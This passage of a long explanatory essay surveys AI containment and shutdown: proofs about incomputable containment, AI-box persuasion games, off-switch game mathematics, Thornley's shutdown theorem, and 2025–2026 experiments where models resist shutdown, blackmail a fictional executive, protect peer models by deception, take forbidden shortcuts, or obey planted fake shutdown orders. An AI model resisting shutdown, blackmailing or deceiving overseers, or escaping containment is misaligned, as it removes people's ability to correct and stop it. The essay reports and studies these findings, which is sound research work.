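3. Running T by itself is harmless. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T finishes on I, and otherwise it never gets as far as the harmful act.
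4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm, with T and I as the input. The answer "harmful" means that T finishes, and the answer "harmless" means that T runs for ever.
5. Harm would thus solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since that is impossible, no such program as Harm can exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that the superintelligence can simulate any other program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They conclude that containing it is "incomputable".

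The proof in "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a strategy that stops the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in every other case. The proof rules out a perfect test of this kind, but not a cautious one that approves only programs it can prove safe and refuses all others, including many harmless ones. At the extreme, a test could refuse every program, which would be safe but useless. The theorem also has no bearing on whether a concrete wall will hold, because a wall doesn't work by predicting harm.

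The proof also doesn't show that any particular system is beyond checking, because individual instances of an undecidable problem can sometimes be solved. One of the paper's own examples is the "busy beaver", the simple program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 the best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the best known program was the busy beaver for that size.

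Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that the verification engineers already do on restricted kinds of software, such as programs for scheduling trains, can't help with a superintelligence, which would have powerful sensors and take the whole world as its input. This seems right as a description of the practical difficulty. Nobody has written down what "harms people" means in terms a program could apply, and a proof about a machine's code would also need an accurate model of everyone who reads its answers. But these obstacles would remain even if the halting problem were solvable, so the theorem adds little to them.

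The proof also doesn't depend on what the machine wants, and it applies equally to people. The paper cites Turing's remark that a person who strictly follows instructions, with something to write on and an eraser, can do whatever a general-purpose computer can. By the same reasoning, no general procedure can determine which people will do harm. Hospitals still hire nurses because they can judge an applicant's character fairly well and because one bad nurse can do only limited damage. People might still be able to judge a human-like superintelligence's character, but they could no longer count on a limit to the damage it could do.

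### The guard as part of the box

Every arrangement that lets people use a confined machine also gives somebody the power to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this weak point with a game in which he played a confined AI and tried, using only argument, to persuade another person playing its gatekeeper to release him. By Armstrong's account, three of the five gatekeepers let him out, even though they would have received $10 for keeping him in.

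This is thin evidence. With only five games, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, and all three wins came from one unusually determined player. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private, so nobody else can tell which arguments worked or whether they would work on a guard with real responsibilities. Releasing him harmed nobody, and the gatekeepers had only $10 to lose. On the other hand, he was only human, and the gatekeepers knew that their one task was to refuse. The games do refute the claim that no sensible person could be talked into releasing an AI.

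Controlled studies of persuasion by AI are much larger, though they test less dramatic decisions. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate set topics online against either another person or the language model GPT-4. Some opponents received basic personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. With those details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64 per cent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive, and it raised the odds by 81 per cent that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate. Without the details, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as people were.

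*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) tested people in a position closer to a guard's. Participants earned money for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader in a chat window steered them towards a right or a wrong one. They followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice about 68 per cent of the time and the advice of human persuaders, who could also earn money, about 60 per cent of the time. The model was more persuasive than people even when its advice was false and cost the participant money.

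People can also deliberately make a model more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Additional training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

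Changing someone's opinion on a tax or answer to a quiz question is very different from persuading them to unlock a bunker. The participants had no training, no colleagues to consult and no orders to refuse. Operators could require two people to agree before anything changed, rotate the guards, or choose guards who had no power to open anything. But these models were far from superintelligent, and a guard would have to resist every attempt. If a guard had a 1 per cent chance of giving in each week, the chance of giving in at least once over a year would exceed 40 per cent. Armstrong adds that a superintelligence could exploit rivalries among its keepers, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off.

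He also warns that altruism does not protect a guard from persuasion, because the machine can offer a world without poverty or disease. A human-like machine could make a simpler appeal by saying that it was lonely and frightened and had done nothing wrong, and all of this might be true. Training people to spot manipulation would not help much against an honest plea, and kind guards would be the most likely to be moved by it. The operators could recruit less sympathetic guards, but a machine with human feelings would notice how they treated it and would have more reason to want to get out.

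## Why a machine might or might not protect its off switch

Even a guard whom nobody can persuade needs a working off switch. A superintelligence might be able to disable the switch before anyone tried to use it, so control depends partly on whether the machine would have a reason to.

### A reason that comes with almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still be harmful, because advanced systems would tend to develop certain drives whatever people built them for. His *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) summarizes the case for self-protection. A machine whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. By the same reasoning, it should gather resources, copy itself and resist changes to its goal. The argument doesn't require the machine to feel anything,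 though some critics have accused Omohundro of treating machines like people. He thinks it applies equally well to companies, committees and bacteria.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalized the idea as *instrumental convergence*. Agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same things, because those things help with many goals in many situations. Survival is an obvious example. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In a passage quoted in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026), Russell explains that a sufficiently intelligent robot sent for coffee would know it will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch becomes a step in fetching the coffee.

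*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) considers what happens if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the chess machine. The machine then has a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in a goal about chess counts against doing so. A human-like machine might at least have some sympathy for the roboticist.

This reason is stronger the more the goal depends on this particular machine. A robot on its way to the coffee shop has little reason to protect its off switch if an identical robot is ready to take over. Omohundro also makes an exception for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. He considered them irrelevant to most real systems, though other researchers have since proposed building machines with that goal.

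### Wanting to live when the work is done

The chess machine pursues survival only as a means to another goal, but humans tend to pursue it as a final goal, according to an essay from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, on Bostrom's argument.

A definition from Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, makes the difference exact. Take two possible worlds that are alike except that the machine is running in one and off in the other. Let V be how much the machine values each world overall, and G how well its goal is achieved there. Mao calls the machine existentially indifferent if, for every such pair,

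V(on) − V(off) = G(on) − G(off).

Such a machine values staying on only as much as its goal requires. For a machine with a human-like fear of death, the right-hand side would need an extra term, s, for the value it places on staying on for its own sake. Once the coffee is on the table, the difference in G shrinks towards zero, but s stays the same. The difference also shrinks if the operators show that a newer machine would do the job better. That would remove the coffee robot's reason to resist, but a machine that feared death might still resist, as most people would if they were to be killed and replaced by someone better qualified.

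Withdrawing a task may not remove a machine's reason to stay on. If a customer decides she doesn't want coffee after all, a robot that wants to do whatever she currently wants no longer has a reason to stay on. A robot whose fixed goal is to fetch coffee still has one, and might deliver the coffee anyway. A human-like machine might happily drop the errand and still not want to be switched off.

A machine can still have an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown after it finishes its task. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson describe a machine that has to make at least a thousand paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps making more and rechecking, using resources to reduce a tiny remaining doubt. They call this entrenchment. Designers may be able to limit it by choosing goals with a deadline, as long as the machine knows what time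 it is. A deadline would not reduce a fear of death, and might make it worse as the date approached.

### Why an uncertain machine would let people decide

Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley looked for conditions under which a machine would leave its switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot considering an action that is worth U to a person, where U may be positive or negative. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what U is. In the simplest version, the person knows. The robot has three options:

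- act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- announce its plan and wait, so that the person can either allow the action or press the off switch.

Acting at once has an expected value of E[U], the average of U over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely the robot thinks they are. A robot that decides alone can therefore get at best the larger of E[U] and 0. If it waits, a person who makes no mistakes will allow the action when U is positive and press the switch when U is negative. The result is worth max(U, 0), meaning U or 0, whichever is larger. In every possible case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average must be at least as large as both E[U] and 0:

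E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U might be positive and might be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never has a negative expected value. The person's choice gives the robot information about whether the action is good.

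Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its action would be worth +10 and a 20 per cent chance that it would be worth −20:

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting, although the robot already thinks the action is probably good.

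The advantage of waiting shrinks if the person makes mistakes. Suppose they choose wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Blocking good actions then reduces the expected value by 8*e*, and allowing bad ones reduces it by another 4*e*. Waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, so it beats acting only if *e* is below 1/3. If the person tosses a coin, waiting is worth 2, half as much as acting, because the person's choice gives the robot no information about whether the action is good.

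A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, where *e* is the person's error rate, so it waits only for someone who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. A robot that is completely certain waits only for someone who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives the same warning about robots that are too sure what people want and know that people are irrational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. A superintelligence might not let its operators switch it off if it thought them as unreliable as toddlers.

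When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, so π′(U) measures how strongly their decisions respond to U. Pr(C) is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess. Waiting is the better choice when the robot is very unsure and the person's decisions track U closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. But a superintelligence that studied people for years would presumably become less uncertain about them, while they kept making mistakes.

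Designers can't simply make the machine very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from, as a superintelligence would. They also note that their robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. A superintelligence good enough at predicting people might know, or think it knew, what they would decide without asking them.

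### Adding a wish to live

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, a human-like machine would value its own survival. Adding a term for this value to the example above shows how much it matters. The addition is only an illustration, and neither the term nor its size comes from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

Let s be the value that the machine puts on still being on afterwards, measured in the same units as the person's gains and losses. Suppose again that the person never errs. If the machine acts at once, it certainly stays on, so acting is worth 4 + s. If it waits, it stays on only when the action is good, which has a probability of 0.8, so waiting is worth 8 + 0.8s. Waiting is better while

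8 + 0.8s > 4 + s, which means while s < 20.

Once s exceeds 20, the machine bypasses the person.

The threshold equals the harm in the bad case because acting or waiting matters only when the action is bad. In that case, the machine does 20 units of harm and survives if it acts, but does no harm and is switched off if it waits. It therefore waits only if it would rather be switched off than do 20 units of harm, however unlikely that harm is.

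A machine with a moderate fear of death might thus accept shutdown to prevent a disaster but resist it over a minor fault. Most shutdowns would probably be for minor reasons, such as saving electricity or installing a newer version. If the bad case involved only 1 unit of harm, the machine would resist at any s above 1. Mistakes by the person ordering the shutdown also lower the threshold. If the person errs one time in ten, the machine stops deferring when s reaches about 11 instead of 20.

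Operators could try to reduce s by promising to restart the machine, but this would work only if it trusted them. Sympathy would instead raise the value of s at which the machine stopped deferring. If it counted people's gains and losses double, it would defer until s reached 40. Two human-like machines with the same fear of death could therefore differ in whether they protected their off switches.

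### When any preference is enough

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) examines how hard it is to build a machine that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that people will press the button if the machine leaves it alone. The machine could lower this to 10 per cent by interfering, or raise it to 90 per cent. Thornley proves that under six conditions, a machine that prefers the outcome in which it stays on will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers the outcome in which it shuts down will reliably try to cause it. Even the slightest preference is enough. In words, the conditions are:

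- The machine's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.
- It doesn't mind shifting probability between outcomes that it considers equally good.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
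- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of getting it.

The proof works because, in this setting, interfering with the button changes only the chance that someone presses it. A machine that prefers to stay on can therefore improve its chances by interfering, and nothing in the conditions gives it a reason not to.

Thornley argues that a machine with no preference about whether its off switch is pressed would struggle to be useful. Suppose a machine can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives six possible short lives, six possible long ones, and 36 pairs of one short and one long. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must then prefer a short life with four facts to that same long life. Each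 long life can therefore tie with at most one short life, so the machine must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

Interference usually uses up resources such as time or computing power, but Thornley shows that a patient machine will often interfere anyway. A useful fact-finding machine should be willing to give up 50 facts today for 101 tomorrow. For the same reason, it would give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding 101 tomorrow. The more patient the machine, the more it would give up to prevent shutdown.

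Developers could train the machine to dislike interfering with the button, so that the third condition would no longer hold. Thornley doubts they could rely on this. A powerful machine could mislead people, threaten them, build a decoy button or get another system to block the real one. Training might teach it to avoid only the tricks its trainers had thought of. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh a temptation much bigger than any it had met in training.

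A human-like machine prefers to stay on, by assumption, but the theorem might not apply to it, because people don't meet all six of the theorem's conditions. Someone who has promised not to touch a switch cares about whether they have touched it. People's choices also depend on which other options are available, and they sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Only the promise gives the machine a reason to leave the switch alone, though, and Thornley's worry about bigger temptations applies to promises too.

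Thornley's argument about the 36 pairs assumes that the machine can compare any two options. His own research drops that assumption. People sometimes can't say which of two careers is better, and still can't after someone adds a small pay rise to one of them. A machine might lack preferences between shorter and longer lives in the same way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also requires such gaps in preferences, along with the kind of uncertainty found in the off-switch game. But a human-like machine probably wouldn't have a gap about how long to live, since most healthy people offered another ten years would know whether they wanted them.

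### What changes when people ask

The philosopher David Thorstad replied to Thornley and to the instrumental argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026). He asks the narrower question of whether it is hard to build a competent machine that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. He thinks the existing arguments don't show that this is hard.

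Thorstad's first example is his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it than not. Once Thorstad tells him to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it, and does. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem concerns a machine's preferences when nobody has asked it to do anything, whereas operators facing a disaster would ask it to stop.

Asking could change the machine's choice in two ways. First, it gives the machine evidence that carrying on may be catastrophic, especially if people make clear how worried they are. This is the same effect that makes waiting worthwhile in the off-switch game. Second, it makes interference an act of defying a request. A machine that cares about respecting people's wishes would mind having done that, even though it might not mind in general whether it has touched a button, so it would no longer meet Thornley's third condition.

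Thorstad also questions the instrumental argument. A machine may have many goals, and survival can help with one of them without being best for all of them together. Catastrophe would also defeat many possible goals, so a machine that wants people to be healthy, or wants their wishes to come true, gains little by staying on to destroy them. Anyone who still expects such a machine to resist shutdown has to assume that it doesn't value these things for their own sake, or that other goals often outweigh them. Thorstad calls these strong premises and says that nobody has yet defended them adequately.

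Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that after training, a machine is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its behaviour in training. In an unfamiliar situation with many ways to stay on and one way to shut down, most of those sets of rewards would favour staying on. Thorstad compares the machine to a person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. If the person has learned not to steal, they will probably leave it alone, however many other things they could do with it. Today's AI systems also learn general concepts such as theft, so he finds it implausible that their training would have no bearing on what they do in new situations.

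The dog is a weaker comparison for a human-like machine because he gives up a snack, while the machine would give up its life, or at least risk it. A request to shut down makes the bad case seem more likely, but in the worked example the likelihood doesn't affect the threshold. The machine's choice depends on whether it cares more about the harm than about its own survival. If the harm is human extinction and the machine has any real affection for people, Thorstad is probably right that it would stop, provided it believed them. His argument is less reassuring about ordinary shutdowns, which he doesn't claim to cover. A machine that resisted those could escape human control long before any catastrophe, and if it thought it would run the world well, it might not regard its own takeover as a catastrophe.

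Thorstad also argues that proposed remedies can make machines much less useful. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained AI agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. In a simple grid world, the agents collect coins and can press a button that postpones the end of the game. In one of Thorstad's examples, the game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins. An agent trained with Cullen and colleagues' method does as well as it can in the time it has, but it chooses at random between the short game and the long one. It would still choose at random if the long game contained a million extra coins, so there is no limit to how many coins it might miss.

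Making an agent indifferent to shutdown reduces its performance, and Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on what the agent is for. A hospital wouldn't want a machine that was indifferent to whether it stayed on long enough to finish an operation. But if nobody could check a superintelligence's motives, operators might reasonably accept a large loss of performance to make it indifferent to shutdown.

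### A machine that wants to be off

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AIs whose only final goal is to shut down, rather than AIs that are indifferent to shutdown. Such a machine would be useless if it could reach the off button freely, so its designers would block access until it had done enough work. For example, they might lock the button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. The machine would work in exchange for access to the button unless it learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe and turn itself off.

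This design uses the drive that usually causes trouble. Armstrong expected tripwires to fail against a superintelligence because it would recognise and avoid them, but this machine wants to set them off. It also has less reason to entrench itself than the paperclip machine. Once it is off, it can't worry about whether it succeeded, and Goldstein and Robinson argue, alluding to Descartes, that a thinking machine can't mistakenly believe that it no longer exists.

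Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, develops the idea with two nested sandboxes. The machine starts in a deliberately weak inner sandbox, inside an outer one that is as strong as its designers can make it. A simple, fast off button sits between the two. The machine's primary goal is shutdown, and its secondary goal, if it can't get out of the inner sandbox, is to help people. Anything dangerous that the machine might learn to do should also give it an easy way out of the inner sandbox. For example, designers worried about internet access could shut the machine down as soon as it managed to visit a particular website, and designers worried about manipulation could let it out for solving puzzles about what other people are thinking.

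Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for this to prevent dangerous AI altogether:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
2. People test a machine at an intermediate level before they try anything stronger.
3. That machine escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. People then stop building stronger machines.

He calls these assumptions strong. A machine that improved itself as fast as Bess's android might skip the intermediate level, and a company whose product kept switching itself off might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

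A machine that wants to be off could also fail in other ways. If it can't reach the button, it might behave badly so that people press it. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI that is asked for cute pictures of animals and makes disturbing ones instead. They suggest punishing this with a slow shutdown that would leave the machine almost off. Much worse, the machine might count every copy of itself, or every similar system, as part of itself and try to destroy the world to make sure that all of them were off. It might also build helpers that didn't share its wish to shut down, or resist attempts to change its goal, since losing the goal would make shutdown less likely.

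Conitzer adds that people might depend on such a machine for years before it worked out how to turn itself off. It might also waste time looking for a way to do so, though he thinks designers could make it give up quickly and return to its work. His most relevant worry here is that a sufficiently capable machine might start to care about its own survival after all.

A human-like machine would care about its off switch from the beginning. If its strongest wish were to stop existing, it would lack the wish to survive, one of the most common human motives. Under Goldstein and Robinson's proposal, shutdown would be its only final goal, so it also couldn't value friendship or people's good opinion for their own sake. Conitzer's secondary goal could allow such feelings, but a machine that grew fond of people might put off pressing the button to stay with them. Making the machine work for the right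 to shut down would also mean keeping it running against its will, and a machine with human feelings would have good reason to resent that. In the worked example, a machine that disliked being on would have a negative s. It would wait for the person's decision as long as s stayed above −10, and below that it would turn itself off without offering to help.

A less drastic change would be to bring s close to zero and leave the other motives alone. Mao proposes training language models towards this indifference, modelled on the state of mind of people who have stopped valuing their own future, but without the suffering. Training a model on 500 artificial examples shifted all five of Mao's measures of its language in the intended direction. But how a model writes about its own ending may not predict what it would do to prevent it. Mao warns that a system could learn to sound calm and still have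 a suppressed wish to continue. Even a truly indifferent system would still have the instrumental reason to avoid being shut down.

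## How current models behave when told they will be shut down

People were arguing about off switches before any machine existed that could test their arguments. Researchers can now give a language model a task, announce a shutdown partway through, and count how often the shutdown fails. The first results looked alarming, but later experiments found that the failure rate depends heavily on how clearly people ask for the shutdown and whether they leave the decision to the model.

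### A maths task with an interruption

In an experiment that Thorstad examines, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. The models fetched each problem by running a command. Partway through, they received a warning that running it again would trigger a script to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

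At this stage, the models were instructed to solve the problems and had no instruction to allow the shutdown. Resisting it could therefore have been a way to finish the task rather than a sign that they objected to being shut down, just as office workers often postpone a software update to finish a report without objecting to updates.

Schlatter and colleagues then made the instructions clearer in steps. Telling the models to comply with a shutdown cut resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Explaining that they should comply even if this interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's resistance to 67 per cent. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent once the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

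Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind eliminated shutdown resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply, which was to keep requesting the next problem. Resistance also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was happening because people were going to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. This is hard to reconcile with a fear of death, since people don't usually become more cooperative when they learn that an interruption will kill them. Perhaps the explanation made the shutdown look like something people wanted rather than a fault in the software.

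Unclear instructions probably don't fully explain why models resist shutdown, since Grok 4 still resisted in two-thirds of runs when told to comply even at the expense of its task. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that Palisade Research, which ran the experiment, suggests training on maths and coding may accidentally teach models to work around obstacles, because it mostly rewards correct answers. A model would then treat shutdown as another obstacle, as the instrumental argument predicts, without needing any wish to live.

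### Blackmail in a fictional company

Chin reports that in 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone made the threats less common but didn't stop them. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, and they had seen no such behaviour in real use.

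The model may have had motives other than avoiding shutdown. Shutdown would also prevent it from reaching its assigned goal, and a model that learned from fiction might treat an inbox containing both a secret and a deadline as the start of a thriller and continue the story. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, point to two results from the same research that help to separate these motives. The threat of replacement alone was enough to produce misconduct, without any conflict over goals. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test. If it had just been playing along with a story, it should have blackmailed more often when it recognised the story. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, though, because the model's own reasoning determined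 which group each run fell into.

These rates are out of date for Claude. Chin reports that, after changes in training, recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test. That is an improvement, but the scenario is now a weak test because it is famous and newer models may have learned from articles about it.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the chance of disaster. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory.

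### The same decision from both sides

Asking a model whether it wants to survive is not very informative, because its developers may have trained it to deny that it does. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead. They gave 23 models 1,000 decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model made every decision twice, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one, with the same scores in front of it. Their self-preservation rate is

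number of scenarios in which the model keeps the old system when it plays the old one, but chooses the new system when it plays the new one ÷ number of all scenarios.

Most of the 23 models voted for their own role both times in more than 40 per cent of cases, whereas a model that judged only by the scores would never do so. The rate was 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the old system's role, models often invented costs of switching that they dismissed in the other role. Chance doesn't explain the results. A model that tossed a coin for each decision would vote for its own role both times in 25 per cent of cases, but it would vote against its own role both times just as often, which Migliarini and colleagues found was extremely rare.

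Models might favor whichever system they are assigned to play because they are acting as advocates, much as a barrister can argue for a landlord on Monday and a tenant on Tuesday without wanting either to win. To check this, Migliarini and colleagues also had the models judge as outsiders. The choices that models made as the new system tended to match their verdicts as outsiders. In the models with the highest rates of inconsistency, the choices made as the old system, which faced replacement, matched those verdicts poorly or ran against them. The role under threat therefore distorted judgment more than the other role did, whereas even-handed advocacy would have distorted both about equally. But the threat was only part of the role, since nobody was going to replace the model that was answering.

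One variation, which bears on what a machine might count as dying, described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system, meaning the same system after some extra training. This lowered the rate from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent in one Qwen model and from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent in a sister model trained to reason at length. Calling the replacement a competitor raised both rates.

A low rate of resistance to replacement can also be misleading. When Migliarini and colleagues used real products' benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any challenger, including some with worse scores. It may have been deferring rather than weighing the evidence. Operators might want a superintelligence to defer that readily about its own shutdown, but they couldn't rely on its advice about when to replace it.

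### Shortcuts in ordinary office work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested models on seven mundane computer tasks, because a dramatic threat may itself provoke dramatic behaviour. In one task the model had to submit an analysis before its virtual computer shut down, and in another it had to cover a budget shortfall. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. Together, the ten models tested took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts.

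When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official procedure in their tasks, so that only the shortcut could finish the job, the number of shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37. Raising the importance of success had no effect, and threatening the model's existence had almost none. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 8 per cent of runs if it was useful and in less than 1 per cent if it was useless.

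The models appear to have been trying to get the work done. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of all 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the model took a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of these, the model had tried the official route first. When the official procedure was blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck.

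### Models that protect other models

When a model protects another model, an unfinished task is a less obvious explanation. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks that could lead to another model's shutdown. The tested model learned about its past dealings with the other model, but nobody asked it to protect that model. All eight protected the other model in some runs, by deceiving people or breaking rules. They did so more often when the other model had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99 per cent. They also protected themselves more when another model was present. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the models worked out the relationship from documents they found during the task.

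In October 2026, newspapers reported similar work by Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford. According to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), AI agents had to supervise another system and switch it off if necessary, but in 38.3 per cent of cases they tried to prevent its shutdown. Some gave ethical reasons, and one said the shutdown would be comparable to murder if it destroyed the data behind the other system's memory or identity.

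Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) also gives a figure of 38 per cent, but describes the agents as sabotaging their *own* shutdown. The difference matters because protecting a partner is not self-preservation. *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre Abschaltung* (2026), in the partisan magazine ZUERST!, adds that the agents had no task for a shutdown to interrupt. If so, an unfinished task can't explain the result, but one report in such a magazine is weak evidence.

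Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports two objections to Potter's conclusions. The first is that what looks like loyalty may be a statistical imitation of human social behaviour. The second comes from Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, who thinks it more accurate to say that models are "just doing weird things" that people should try to understand better. Models protect cooperative partners more strongly, which fits the imitation explanation, since people also stand up more readily for colleagues who have helped them. Under either explanation, the behaviour is a problem for operators who plan to use one AI to guard another.

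### What the newest models do

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested much newer models, with very different results. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of real and simulated programming work. They gave each model a way to check a digital signature, so that it could tell a genuine order from a forgery. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of requests, depending on the kind of work. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had failure rates of 1.1 per cent or less. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks.

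The 88 to 95 per cent from the maths experiment therefore doesn't apply to newer models given a clear, verifiable order. The two experiments differ too much to show how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the order. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5's rate on one set of tasks rose from 0 to 23 per cent and Qwen's from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent.

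Some of this caution is reasonable, because a model that obeys any shutdown order it reads is as easy for a saboteur to switch off as it is for its operators. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown orders in the files that models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none.

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models in 142 scenarios and found self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of nearly 7,000 episodes, with rates ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their broad definition covers resistance to replacement, restriction and retraining as well as shutdown, and includes models that protested and then complied. In 70 per cent of the self-preservation cases, though, or about 18 per cent of all episodes, the step that people needed never happened.

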